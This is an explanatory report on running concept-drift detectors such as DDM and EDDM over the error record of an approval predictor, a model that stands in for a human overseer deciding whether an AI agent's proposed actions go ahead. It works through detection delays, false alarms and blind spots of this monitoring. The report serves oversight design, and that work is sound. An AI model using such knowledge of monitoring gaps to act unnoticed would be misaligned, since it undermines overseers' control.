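# Concept-drift detectors on the error streams of models that predict human judgments

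## Models that predict human judgments, and the record of their errors

A concept-drift detector is a statistical procedure that checks a stream of data item by item and signals when the pattern seems to have changed. DDM, EDDM, ADWIN and the Page-Hinkley test are four standard detectors. People usually run them on systems that forecast prices or flag card fraud, but they apply equally to a model that predicts what a particular person would decide. Such a model learns from the person's past decisions, so if the person's standards later change, it keeps making predictions based on the old ones. One way to detect this is to keep collecting a few of the person's real decisions, record whether the model predicted each one correctly, and run a detector on that record.

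The main case here is an approval predictor, a model that predicts whether a person (the overseer) would approve an action that an AI agent proposes.

### Why predict a decision instead of asking for it

The oldest reason for building models that predict human judgments is to save labour. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human watch an agent learn Atari games for about four and a half hours and block any move that would cause a "catastrophe", such as losing a life. They trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours at full game speed. Nobody could have watched the whole run, since such agents may need 100 million steps. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe in two simple games. In a third, where catastrophes were more varied, it cut their rate by a factor of 50 but did not eliminate them.

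People also become less attentive as they review more requests. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, by default asked its users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. The company built a classifier to replace the human approver. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later acceptance rate of 97% and describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among routine requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary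 work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype that combines both kinds of review, built by an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person.

These numbers make it harder to say what counts as a correct answer, because a program that approved everything would agree with 97% of users' clicks. Anthropic's classifier avoids this problem because it applies written rules about danger and consent instead of imitating clicks. A strict approval predictor learns only from the overseer's decisions, so it matters that the overseer made them with some care. The same is true of audited labels, which are real decisions by the overseer, collected to check predictions. A tired overseer who starts approving things without much thought will look the same in the record as one whose standards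 have relaxed.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) followed nine expert users as they graded a language model's outputs, and found that they revised their criteria while grading. Two of them first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs that listed mostly proper nouns. Another admitted to giving bad grades just to stay consistent with earlier ones, so a label can reflect a grader's earlier standard rather than the current one.

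People are also inconsistent when nothing has changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases throughout. On average, participants departed from their own usual answer to a repeated case 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case was hard. A predictor that always gave a person's usual answer would be wrong that often on those cases. In three of four tests on the 153 least stable participants, models trained on one session also made more errors on sessions further from it. The study spanned about two weeks, a short time for moral views to change, and choices alone could not show how much of this trend was a considered change of mind.

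### The error stream

Each time an agent proposes an action, the approval predictor outputs "approve" or "refuse". The overseer also decides on some of the actions, preferably without seeing the prediction. Each of these decisions adds one entry to the record, 0 if it matches the prediction and 1 if it differs. Actions the overseer didn't decide on add no entry.

| Proposed action | Prediction | Overseer's decision | Entry |
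|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary build files | approve | approve | 0 |
| Install a package the project already lists | approve | not asked | none |
| Overwrite the history of a shared code branch | refuse | refuse | 0 |
| Send a draft report to an outside contractor | approve | refuse | 1 |
| Restart a test server | approve | approve | 0 |
| Read last month's billing records | refuse | approve | 1 |

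The error stream from these six lines is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012) treats such a stream as a series of flips of a biased coin, where the probability *p* of a 1 is the model's error rate. Detecting drift then means detecting a rise in *p*. The calculation doesn't use the model's internals, so the same detector works with any model.

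The error stream records wrong approvals and wrong refusals alike as 1s, as the table shows, although a wrong refusal may do far less harm. The two mistakes can also occur at very different rates. Anthropic found that its classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. If dangerous proposals are rare, the rate of wrong approvals among them could double with little change in the combined error rate.

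### What can change, and how fast

Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, use "concept drift" for a change over time in the relation between the input and the target. For an approval predictor, this is the relation between a proposed action and the overseer's decision on it. Other writers apply the term to any change in the data and call a change in the input-target relation real drift. In virtual drift, the mix of incoming cases changes but the correct label for each case stays the same. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the example of a weather model trained on autumn data that starts to receive winter data. The Blocker's inputs also drifted in this way, because the agent it guarded kept learning and reaching new situations.

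An error stream cannot distinguish a change in the overseer's judgments from a change in the mix of actions. Suppose an approval predictor is wrong on 5% of file edits and 30% of network requests. If the agent makes four edits for every request, the overall error rate is 10%. If it moves on to work with two edits for every three requests, the rate rises to 20%, although the overseer has not changed. The error rate may also stay the same when the overseer becomes stricter about one kind of action and more lenient about another. Ross and colleagues set such cases aside as very rare and harmless to performance. That is reasonable if all errors are equally harmful, but less so if the new errors are wrong approvals.

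Changes also differ in pace. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes each drift by its start, its end and the distance between them, called the width. An abrupt change has width zero, as when a company issues a new security policy on Monday and the overseer applies it from the first case. In a gradual change, the old and new standards coexist for a while, and the overseer applies the new one more and more often. Some authors reserve "incremental" for a standard that moves through intermediate positions. A recurring change brings back an earlier standard, as when an overseer becomes strict before every product release and relaxes afterwards. A model retrained on the strict weeks will be out of date again when they end.

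### Models that keep learning and models that stay fixed

Which error rates are suspicious depends on whether the model is still learning. Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced DDM in *Learning with Drift Detection*. They assumed a model that receives the right answer after every prediction and improves with it. Such a model's error rate should fall as long as the world doesn't change, so a significant rise suggests drift. When DDM detects drift, it automatically discards the old examples and trains a new model on those that arrived since the first warning.

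An approval predictor is more often frozen after it has been trained and checked, as with the Blocker, which replaced its human trainer once it performed well enough. Because a frozen model is no longer learning, its error rate should stay flat if neither the overseer nor the mix of cases changes, and the natural comparison is with the rate measured at the start. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) make this comparison in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Their test raises a warning only when there is enough evidence that the error rate exceeds its starting level by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, so it ignores shifts that do little damage. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise measures a deployed model against its nominal level.

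The classic detectors were developed in the first setting. They can legitimately be used on a frozen predictor, but some of their design choices address a problem that it does not have. They also generally assume that the true label arrives right after each prediction, but an overseer who labelled every case would not need a predictor.

### A running example

This report compares the detectors on one numerical example. A frozen approval predictor is wrong on 10% of the first 1,000 audited labels. The overseer's standards then change abruptly, and the predictor is wrong on 20% of labels after that. The overseer supplies 20 audited labels a day, so the change comes at the end of day 50, and a detection delay of 100 labels is five days.

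The record gains about two errors a day before the change and about four a day afterwards. The average over the whole record barely rises, and a week after the change it is roughly 11.2% (128 errors in 1,140 labels). Any useful detector has to give recent labels more weight than a plain average does, even though there are few of them.

### False alarms and delay

Few labels make for a noisy estimate. Toss a fair coin 100 times and the number of heads will usually miss 50 by several. The standard error of a proportion gives the typical size of the miss:

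standard error = sqrt(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the true probability and *n* the number of trials. For the coin it is 0.05, so about two times in three the share of heads falls between 45% and 55%. For a predictor with a 10% error rate it is 6.7 percentage points over one day's 20 labels, 3 points over 100 labels, and just under 1 point over 1,000. Halving the noise takes four times the labels.

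A stationary stream, one whose underlying error probability does not change, will still have days with unusually many errors. With 20 predictions a day, a predictor with a constant 10% error probability will make four or more errors on about one day in seven or eight, which is at least the average for a 20% predictor. The 20% predictor will make two or fewer errors on about one day in five, and those days will look normal because the 10% predictor averages two.

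A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. The average run length is the mean number of labels before a detector raises a false alarm on a stationary stream. The detection delay is the number of labels, or days, between a change and the alarm. Three crude rules that count errors in separate blocks of labels show how the average run length and the detection delay rise and fall together in the running example. The figures are calculated from the binomial distribution.

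| Rule: raise an alarm at | Average run length | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more errors in a day's 20 labels | about 150 labels (7.5 days) | about 34 labels (1.7 days) |
| 17 or more errors in 100 labels | about 4,900 labels (8 months) | about 124 labels (6 days) |
| 20 or more errors in 100 labels | about 50,000 labels (7 years) | about 185 labels (9 days) |

The first rule is quick but useless, because an overseer who got a false alarm every week would soon stop reading the alarms. Ross and colleagues make the same point with a detector that reports five changes in 500 observations. If it produces a false alarm every 100 observations on average, all five may be noise, but if it produces one every 5,000, most are probably real. An overseer therefore needs to know this average interval, called the average run length, to interpret an alarm.

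Better detectors improve on these rules, but they still trade detection speed against false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated stream that changes at observation 500. With the alarm threshold at 2, the detector responds 60 observations after the change. Lowering the threshold to 1 would shorten that delay, but it also causes a false alarm at observation 112.

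They also give the theoretical rate of exchange. As false alarms become very rare, the shortest average delay that any detector can achieve grows like ln(average run length)/*D*. Here *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell data after the change from data before it. For an error rate that moves from *p*₀ to *p*₁,

*D* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))

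which comes to 0.044 for a move from 10% to 20%. The formula gives delays of 156 labels at an average run length of 1,000 and 207 at 10,000. Those totals are not firm minimums, because the formula is exact only in the limit, and at run lengths this short a well-tuned detector can be faster. The difference between them is more reliable: making false alarms ten times rarer costs about 52 more labels, or under three days. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the run length, caution is fairly cheap when the change is large. It is expensive when the change is small. If the overseer's new standards raised the error rate only from 10% to 12%, *D* would fall to 0.0021, and the same tenfold reduction in false alarms would cost about 1,100 labels, or 55 days.

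## DDM: comparing the error rate with its lowest past level

DDM, the Drift Detection Method, keeps a plain average of the whole error stream and raises an alarm when that average rises too far above its lowest past level. Gama and colleagues published it in 2004, and the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) lists it among the most-referenced detection algorithms. DDM has no window length to set and stores only a few numbers.

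### The algorithm

After each audited label, DDM updates the running error rate *p*ᵢ, which is the share of errors among the first *i* labels, and its standard error:

*s*ᵢ = sqrt(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*i*)

DDM also stores the values of *p* and *s* from when their sum was lowest, called *p*ₘᵢₙ and *s*ₘᵢₙ. Because the sum includes *s*, a low error rate is more likely to set a new minimum when it is calculated from more labels. An error rate of 10% gives a sum of 15.5% with 30 labels and 10.9% with 1,000.

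DDM then compares the current sum with two thresholds:

- Warning level: *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ ≥ *p*ₘᵢₙ + 2*s*ₘᵢₙ
- Drift level: *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ ≥ *p*ₘᵢₙ + 3*s*ₘᵢₙ

At the warning level, DDM starts storing examples. If the sum falls back, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm. If the sum reaches the drift level, DDM trains a new model on the examples since the warning and starts a new record. *Learning under Concept Drift* describes building the new model from the warning onwards while the old one keeps making predictions. An overseer can also use only the alarm and decide separately whether to retrain.

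The thresholds are less strict than they look, because *s*ᵢ appears on the left-hand side. Soon after the low point, *s*ᵢ is still close to *s*ₘᵢₙ, so it cancels one of the standard errors on the right. The running error rate then has to rise by only about one standard error to cause a warning and about two to reach the drift level.

### The running example

Suppose the errors in the running example arrive exactly at their average rates, 10% up to label 1,000 and 20% after it, and DDM has raised no false alarm before the change. The sum *p* + *s* is then lowest at label 1,000, where *p*ₘᵢₙ is 10% and *s*ₘᵢₙ is 0.95 percentage points. The warning level is therefore 11.90%, and the drift level is 12.85%.

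After *m* further labels the running error rate is (100 + 0.2*m*)/(1,000 + *m*). The sum of this rate and its standard error reaches the warning level at *m* = 106, a little over five days after the change. It reaches the drift level at *m* = 239, so the detection delay is about 12 days. By then the predictor has made about 148 errors in 1,239 labels, which gives a running rate of 11.93% with a standard error of 0.92 points.

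Real errors arrive irregularly, which alone would typically make the alarm about 80 labels earlier or later. Even so, DDM is slow here compared with the crude rule of raising an alarm at 17 errors in a block of 100 labels, which detects the same change after about 124 labels on average.

If DDM retrained the predictor automatically, it would train only on the 134 labels from the warning to the alarm. All of them would reflect the overseer's new standards, as the warning level is meant to ensure. But 134 labels are few for learning what a person would approve, and DDM would have discarded 105 earlier labels that also came after the change.

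DDM takes much longer to detect a gradual change. If the error rate climbed evenly from 10% to 20% over 1,000 labels, the sum would reach the drift level about 890 labels, or 45 days, after the climb began. By then the predictor would be wrong on nearly 19% of new cases. Khan and Sadaoui recommend DDM for sudden rather than gradual changes.

### Why a long quiet history slows the alarm

The delay depends on how many labels came before the change. Call this number *n*, and let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the error rates before and after. After *m* new labels, the running rate has risen by

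(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *m*/(*n* + *m*)

because only a fraction *m*/(*n* + *m*) of the record comes from the new period. The rise needed for an alarm is about 2*s*ₘᵢₙ, or 2 × sqrt(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*). When *m* is small compared with *n*, setting the two equal gives

*m* ≈ 2 × sqrt(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) × sqrt(*n*)/(*p*₁ − *p*₀)

As the history grows, each new error raises the running rate by less, in proportion to 1/*n*. The running rate also becomes more precise, so a smaller rise is enough for detection, but this required rise shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*. The delay therefore grows roughly with √*n*.

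The approximation gives 190 labels for *n* = 1,000 and 600 for *n* = 10,000. It is somewhat low because it ignores the growth of the record after the change. The full calculation gives these delays for the move from 10% to 20%:

| Quiet labels before the change | Labels to the warning level | Labels to the drift level |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (50 days) | 106 (5 days) | 239 (12 days) |
| 4,000 (200 days) | 200 (10 days) | 422 (21 days) |
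| 10,000 (500 days) | 310 (16 days) | 641 (32 days) |

So a predictor that has worked well for more than a year would keep using outdated standards for a month before DDM raised the alarm, compared with 12 days if the standards changed after only 50 days.

A short history causes a worse problem when the change is small. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to only 12% after 1,000 quiet labels. The running rate can approach 12% but not pass it, and the sum *p* + *s* never gets above about 12.1%. The drift level is 12.85%, so on the expected path DDM issues a warning after about 1,900 more labels but never raises an alarm. With 10,000 quiet labels, the drift level is 10.9% and DDM does raise an alarm, but only after about 4,800 more labels, or eight months.

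One remedy is RDDM, a later variant of DDM that discards old samples and recalculates its statistics from recent ones. By default, a stable period can reach 40,000 labels before RDDM cuts it to 7,000 (Haug, 2022, *module change_detection.tornado.rddm*). Those defaults suit fast data streams. At 20 audited labels a day, 40,000 labels take five and a half years to collect, so anyone using RDDM on an overseer's decisions would have to choose a far smaller limit. The defaults also lower the drift multiplier from 3 to 2.258, which in the running example would bring the alarm forward to about 138 labels but also cause more false alarms.

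### The assumptions, and a frozen model of a person

DDM treats errors as independent events with the same probability. An agent's proposals often come in runs of similar actions, and a predictor that misjudges one of them will probably misjudge the next. An overseer may also be stricter on some days than on others. Both make errors cluster, which makes DDM's standard error too small. If errors on the same day had a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the running rate would be nearly twice what DDM assumes (1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95), and three of DDM's standard errors would equal only about two true ones. Auditing a random sample of each day's actions, rather than a consecutive run, would reduce the clustering that comes from repetitive work.

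The algorithm also needs at least 30 labels, because it approximates the binomial distribution of errors with a normal curve. An overseer supplies that many in a day and a half. But a predictor with a 10% error rate makes only three errors on average in 30 labels, so the true distribution is still noticeably lopsided.

DDM's third assumption, that the error rate falls as long as nothing changes, fails for a frozen predictor. A new low usually reflects real improvement in a model that is still learning, but if a frozen predictor has a constant 10% error probability, its measured error rate can drop below 10% only by chance. DDM then takes its reference point, *p*ₘᵢₙ, from the largest of these chance dips.

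Freezing the model helps detection because its errors remain visible for as long as it stays in use. A model that adapts by itself may learn the new standards so quickly that its errors subside before a detector has gathered enough evidence. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) found that detectors that add up evidence over time missed strong drifts when monitoring self-adapting models at their default settings. A static model removed the problem, but its accuracy after the most complete changes was up to about 24 percentage points lower.

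DDM is designed to receive the correct label after every prediction, but it can run on the audited labels alone, as in the running example. Its delay then depends on the number of audits, not the number of actions, so a predictor that handles 2,000 actions a day would process about 24,000 before the alarm. If the overseer mostly audits difficult cases, the running error rate will measure the predictor's performance on those cases rather than on all its actions.

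### What the 95% and 99% levels mean

Gama and colleagues describe the warning level as 95% confidence and the drift level as 99%. These percentages apply to a single comparison, with a sample size fixed in advance and a reference value chosen without looking at the data. DDM makes a new comparison after every label and picks its reference value from the same noisy record it is testing, so the 99% level doesn't mean that it raises a false alarm 1% of the time.

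*Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* (Ackerman, Dube and Farchi, 2020) explains how repeated comparisons make a false alarm more likely. If a test gives a false alarm with probability α on one window of unchanged data, the probability of at least one false alarm in *w* independent windows is 1 − (1 − α)^*w*. With α at 5% and ten windows, this is about 40%.

Successive values of DDM's running rate share most of their data, so the inflation is slower than this formula implies, but it is still large. Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a trial's accumulating results before it ends. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts McPherson's finding that ten unadjusted checks raise a nominal 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. To hold the overall rate at 5%, each of the ten checks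 would need a threshold of 1.07%. DDM makes 971 unadjusted checks in its first 1,000 labels.

Using the lowest past level as the reference adds to the problem, especially early on. Suppose a predictor has a constant 10% error probability and is wrong on labels 20, 40, 50, 60 and 70. At label 39 it has made one error, so DDM stores an error rate of 2.56% and a standard error of 2.53 points, which puts the drift level at 10.16%. At label 70 the running rate is 7.14% and its standard error is 3.08 points. These add up to 10.22%, so DDM reports drift. Yet the predictor has made only five errors in 70 labels, where seven were expected, and four in the 31 labels after label 39, where about three were expected.

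Such a lucky start isn't rare. A predictor with a 10% error rate makes at most one error in its first 39 labels about 9% of the time, and none in its first 30 about 4% of the time. In that second case, the stored rate and standard error are both zero, so DDM will raise an alarm at the next error, if not before.

The 30-label minimum is meant to prevent this. According to the documentation for *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM*, a widely used implementation from scikit-multiflow, it avoids false detections at the start, when a single label has a large effect on the average. Users can increase the minimum. A few hundred labels would be more sensible for an approval predictor with a 10% error rate, though DDM then could not signal drift for about the first two weeks.

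After a long period without drift, the same thresholds are very hard to reach by chance. With 1,000 such labels and a stored rate of 10%, an unchanged predictor would have to make about 48 errors in the next 239 labels to set off the alarm at that point. The expected number is 24, so the surplus is about five standard deviations. With fixed settings, DDM is thus prone to false alarms when its record is short and slow to respond when its record is long. Ross and colleagues argue that a false alarm should be equally likely at any point in the stream, and their own detector recalculates the threshold as the estimated error rate changes.

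The multipliers 2 and 3 are therefore best treated as sensitivity settings. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, likewise criticizes DDM's thresholds for giving no false-alarm guarantee under continuous monitoring, and Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, found that DDM raised false alarms on stationary data at every setting tested. One can estimate DDM's average run length for a particular predictor by running the detector on many simulated streams with that predictor's error rate held constant.

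### The original experiments

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets, each with two equally common classes and 1,000 examples per context, their term for a period in which the correct rule stays the same. In most datasets the rule changed abruptly. In SINE1, for example, points below a sine curve were positive in the first context and negative in the next. They ran a perceptron (a simple model that separates classes with a straight line), a neural network and a decision tree, each with and without DDM. The table gives the final model's error rate without and with detection for four of the datasets.

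| Dataset | Perceptron | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAGGER (simple rules about size, colour and shape) | 4.8% → 2.9% | 35.1% → 0.2% | 26.5% → 1.6% |
| SINE1 (rule reversed) | 12.6% → 11.5% | 48.9% → 1.9% | 49.0% → 8.1% |
| GAUSS (noisy, rule reversed) | 38.4% → 38.6% | 39.5% → 15.0% | 38.0% → 14.4% |
| CIRCLES (gradual change) | 41.0% → 41.3% | 23.3% → 22.5% | 20.5% → 10.9% |

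The improvement on SINE1 is large because DDM discards the old examples, which contradict the new ones after the rule reverses. A model trained on both does little better than guessing. The perceptron gained little on any dataset and did slightly worse with DDM on three of the eight. Gama and colleagues concluded that DDM works best with learning algorithms that can represent more complex rules.

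These results show that DDM can find large changes and that retraining afterwards helps. They are weaker evidence about an overseer whose standards shift moderately, because a reversed rule turns most correct predictions into errors. If the error rate jumped from 10% to 90% after 1,000 labels, DDM would reach its drift level in about 24 labels, a tenth of the delay in the running example.

The table also doesn't report how long DDM took or how often it raised a false alarm. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* criticises judging detectors by the accuracy of a retrained model, because that accuracy also depends on how well the model adapts. A false alarm may barely lower the measured accuracy, since a model that learns quickly soon recovers from losing its old examples.

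Gama and colleagues then used 45,312 half-hourly records from the New South Wales electricity market, covering May 1996 to December 1998. The task for a decision tree was to predict whether the price would be above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. Nobody knew when, or whether, the underlying pattern had changed. For comparison, they trained trees on all the earlier data and on the last year alone. They also tried more than 130 starting dates for the training data and chose the one with the lowest test error, which requires already having the test answers.

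| Test period | All earlier data | Last year only | DDM | Best starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last day | 18.7% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Last week | 23.5% | 24.7% | 19.9% | 19.0% |

DDM matched the best starting date on the one-day test and came close on the one-week test, after cutting the training data to roughly the last 75 to 80 days. Both samples are small. A day has 48 half-hours, so an error rate of 10.4% is five mistakes and 12.5% is six. The one-week result is somewhat firmer, with 67 mistakes in 336 predictions using DDM and 79 using all the data. When Ross and colleagues later ran three other detectors on the same market's data, each with its best settings, all three gave the same accuracy, 86% with one classifier and 88% with another. Accuracy on these data is therefore a poor way to compare how well detectors find changes.

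The only test of false alarms used ADULT, a dataset drawn from a census at a single point in time, so the correct rule should be stable. DDM, combined with a decision tree, never reported drift, and Gama and colleagues took this as evidence that the method is robust to false alarms. This evidence is very weak, because a detector that raised a false alarm on half of all stable datasets would still have an even chance of reporting no drift on this one.

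ADULT has tens of thousands of records, but its length adds less evidence about false alarms than one might expect. The running error rate becomes steadier as the record grows, and between labels 10,000 and 20,000 it moves by about as many of its own standard errors as between labels 100 and 200. The last 10,000 labels of a long stream therefore give DDM far fewer chances to raise a false alarm than 100 separate streams of 100 labels would. The decision tree was also still learning, and a falling error rate keeps the running average close to its minimum and away from the drift level, a protection that a frozen approval predictor lacks.

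## EDDM: watching the distance between errors

EDDM, the Early Drift Detection Method, counts how many labels pass between one error and the next. It raises an alarm when these gaps become short compared with their past peak. Manuel Baena-García and colleagues published it in 2006, two years after DDM. The "early" refers to gradual change. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes EDDM as an extension of DDM for slow drifts that DDM had failed to catch. EDDM's second author, del Campo Ávila, explains in *Nuevos enfoques en aprendizaje incremental* (2007) that the method watches how quickly the observed distribution changes, so that a learning program can anticipate a change of concept.

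### The algorithm

If a predictor is wrong on labels 12, 15 and 31, the gaps between its errors are 3 and 16. At each new error, EDDM updates the mean *g* and the standard deviation *σ* of all the gaps since the record began. It then calculates *g* + 2*σ* and stores the highest value so far, *M*. scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM* gives the two thresholds as ratios:

- Warning level: (*g* + 2*σ*)/*M* < 0.95
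- Drift level: (*g* + 2*σ*)/*M* < 0.90

EDDM starts making comparisons only after 30 errors. After an alarm, it retrains the model and starts a new record, as DDM does.

The documentation of Menelaus, an open-source Python library, explains *g* + 2*σ* as an approximation to the 95th percentile of the gaps, the length that only one gap in twenty exceeds. This works well for a predictor with a constant error probability *p*, whose gaps follow a geometric distribution:

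P(gap = *k*) = (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) × *p*

The mean of this distribution is 1/*p* and its standard deviation is sqrt(1 − *p*)/*p*. At a 10% error rate these are 10 and about 9.5 labels, so *g* + 2*σ* is 29.0, and 95% of gaps are 29 labels or shorter. The standard deviation is nearly as large as the mean because the gaps vary widely. More than a quarter of them are three labels or fewer, and about one in eight is longer than 20.

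### The running example

This example again assumes that the record follows its expected path and produces no false alarm before the change. After 1,000 labels, EDDM has about 100 gaps, and the stored maximum of their mean plus two standard deviations is 29.0. This puts the warning level at 27.5 and the drift level at 26.1. After the change, new gaps have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4.5. As they are added, the sum falls to the warning level about 83 labels after the change and to the drift level after about 186 labels, or nine days, compared with 239 labels for DDM.

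EDDM's lead over DDM is larger when the change is gradual. If the error rate climbs evenly from 10% to 20% over 1,000 labels, EDDM reaches the drift level about 645 labels after the climb begins, when the predictor is wrong on 16.5% of new cases, while DDM takes about 890 labels. EDDM detects a rise from 10% to only 12% after about 1,300 labels, whereas DDM never detects it on the expected path. A rise to less than about 11.1% is too small even for EDDM, because the sum then settles above 90% of its old maximum.

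EDDM is faster than DDM here largely because its threshold is easier to reach. It raises the alarm when the running error rate reaches 11.6%, and DDM when it reaches 11.9%. Measuring gaps contributes less to the lead, because EDDM's mean gap is the reciprocal of DDM's running error rate. The gaps add up to the position of the latest error, so 100 errors in 1,000 labels mean both an average gap of 10 and an error rate of 10%. EDDM's mean also gives old labels just as much weight as DDM's does.

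With a longer history, the order reverses. The rise that DDM requires shrinks as the record grows, but EDDM always requires the same 10% fall in its sum. After the error rate moves from 10% to 20%, the sum falls that far only once new gaps make up about 27% of the record, so the delay grows in direct proportion to the number of labels before the change.

| Quiet labels before the change | EDDM's delay | DDM's delay |
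|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (50 days) | 186 labels (9 days) | 239 labels (12 days) |
| 4,000 (200 days) | 744 labels (37 days) | 422 labels (21 days) |
| 10,000 (500 days) | 1,859 labels (93 days) | 641 labels (32 days) |

The two detectors are equally fast after about 1,500 quiet labels, or 75 days. If the predictor has worked well for longer than that, EDDM is slower.

The standard deviation reflects the order in which errors arrive, which DDM ignores, but this can delay the alarm. Suppose the overseer's new standards affect one kind of action, which the agent proposes four times in a row each day. The predictor then makes four consecutive errors followed by 16 correct predictions, which is still a 20% error rate. The gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 17. Their mean is 5, as before, but the long gap makes the standard deviation 6.9 instead of 4.5, and the delay grows from 186 labels to about 293.

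### The same ratio for short and long records

EDDM's thresholds don't depend on the number of errors observed. *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* (2021) calls the values 0.95 and 0.90 empirical recommendations, and they don't correspond to any particular confidence level. After 30 errors at a 10% error rate, the mean gap has a standard error of 9.5/√30, or 1.7 labels, which is 17% of its value. The standard deviation is even less certain because it depends heavily on the few longest gaps. As a result, *g* + 2*σ* has a standard error of about 22%, more than twice the 10% fall that counts as drift.

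| Errors so far | Labels needed at a 10% error rate | Standard error of *g* + 2*σ* | A 10% fall, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 (15 days) | 22% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 (50 days) | 12% | 0.8 |
| 300 | 3,000 (150 days) | 7% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 (500 days) | 4% | 2.7 |

One long run without errors can be enough to cause a false alarm. Suppose the sum is 29.0 after 40 typical gaps, and the next gap is 50 labels. That gap raises the sum to 33.4 and the drift level to 30.1. If the predictor carries on exactly as before, the sum will return to 29.0, which is below the new drift level, so EDDM will eventually raise a false alarm. At a 10% error rate, a gap of 50 or more occurs about once in 175 errors.

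It is therefore generous to assume that the running example gets through its first 1,000 labels without a false alarm. Even if EDDM compared the sum only at the 30th and 100th errors, a normal approximation suggests that the sum would have fallen by more than 10% in over a quarter of unchanged records. EDDM actually compares the sum at every error in between with its highest value so far, which makes a false alarm considerably more likely.

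*From XAI to MLOps* (2024) interprets the stored maximum as the moment when the model best represents the current concept. But the gaps between a frozen approval predictor's errors have no upward trend, so the maximum marks only the luckiest point in the record, as DDM's minimum does.

Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Requiring a fall of three standard errors after 30 errors would mean lowering the drift threshold from 0.90 to about 0.35. But if a predictor's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the ratio never falls below 0.48, however long the predictor runs, so EDDM would miss the change. After 1,000 errors, the same requirement gives a threshold of 0.89, close to the default. The default threshold therefore suits a record of more than a thousand errors, which would take an overseer supplying 20 labels a day well over a year to produce.

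Another option is to adjust the response continuously as the ratio changes, instead of waiting for it to trigger an alarm. *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* uses the ratio this way to control self-labelling in a model that receives few human labels and partly trains on its own predictions. An overseer could similarly audit more actions as the ratio falls from 1 towards 0.9. The ratio would be just as noisy, but a chance fall would lead to some extra labelling instead of the loss of a working model.

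### Waiting for 30 errors

EDDM waits for 30 errors before it starts, while DDM waits for only 30 labels. EDDM's wait is longest for the most accurate predictors. At a 10% error rate, 30 errors take about 300 labels, or 15 days. At 5% they take 600 labels, and at 2% they take 1,500, which is two and a half months without monitoring.

A change during the wait also distorts the reference value. Suppose a predictor is wrong on 5% of labels, and its error rate doubles after 200 labels, when it has made ten errors. It reaches 30 errors by label 400, so two thirds of the gaps in the first comparison already reflect the overseer's new standards. The stored maximum therefore starts at about 42 instead of the 59 that a record from before the change would have given. EDDM still raises an alarm, about 374 labels after the change. If the standards had changed on the first day, EDDM would have had no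 earlier period to compare with.

EDDM clears its record after each alarm, so the wait for 30 errors begins again. If the alarm was false and the predictor is still wrong on 10% of labels, the overseer loses another 15 days of monitoring on average. If the alarm was real but nobody retrains the predictor, it is wrong on 20% of labels and makes the next 30 errors in about 150 labels, or seven and a half days. EDDM then sets its new maximum using errors made at this higher rate.

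Software libraries describe this minimum inconsistently. heimdall's *Adapted Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) method*, for the statistical language R, has separate settings for the minimum number of labels and the minimum number of errors, both 30 by default. datadriftR's *EDDM*, also for R, has a single setting that is named for instances but documented as a number of errors. Menelaus's documentation describes the minimum as a number of samples, but its code counts errors. Someone who took that documentation literally would expect monitoring to start after a day and a half instead of 15 days.

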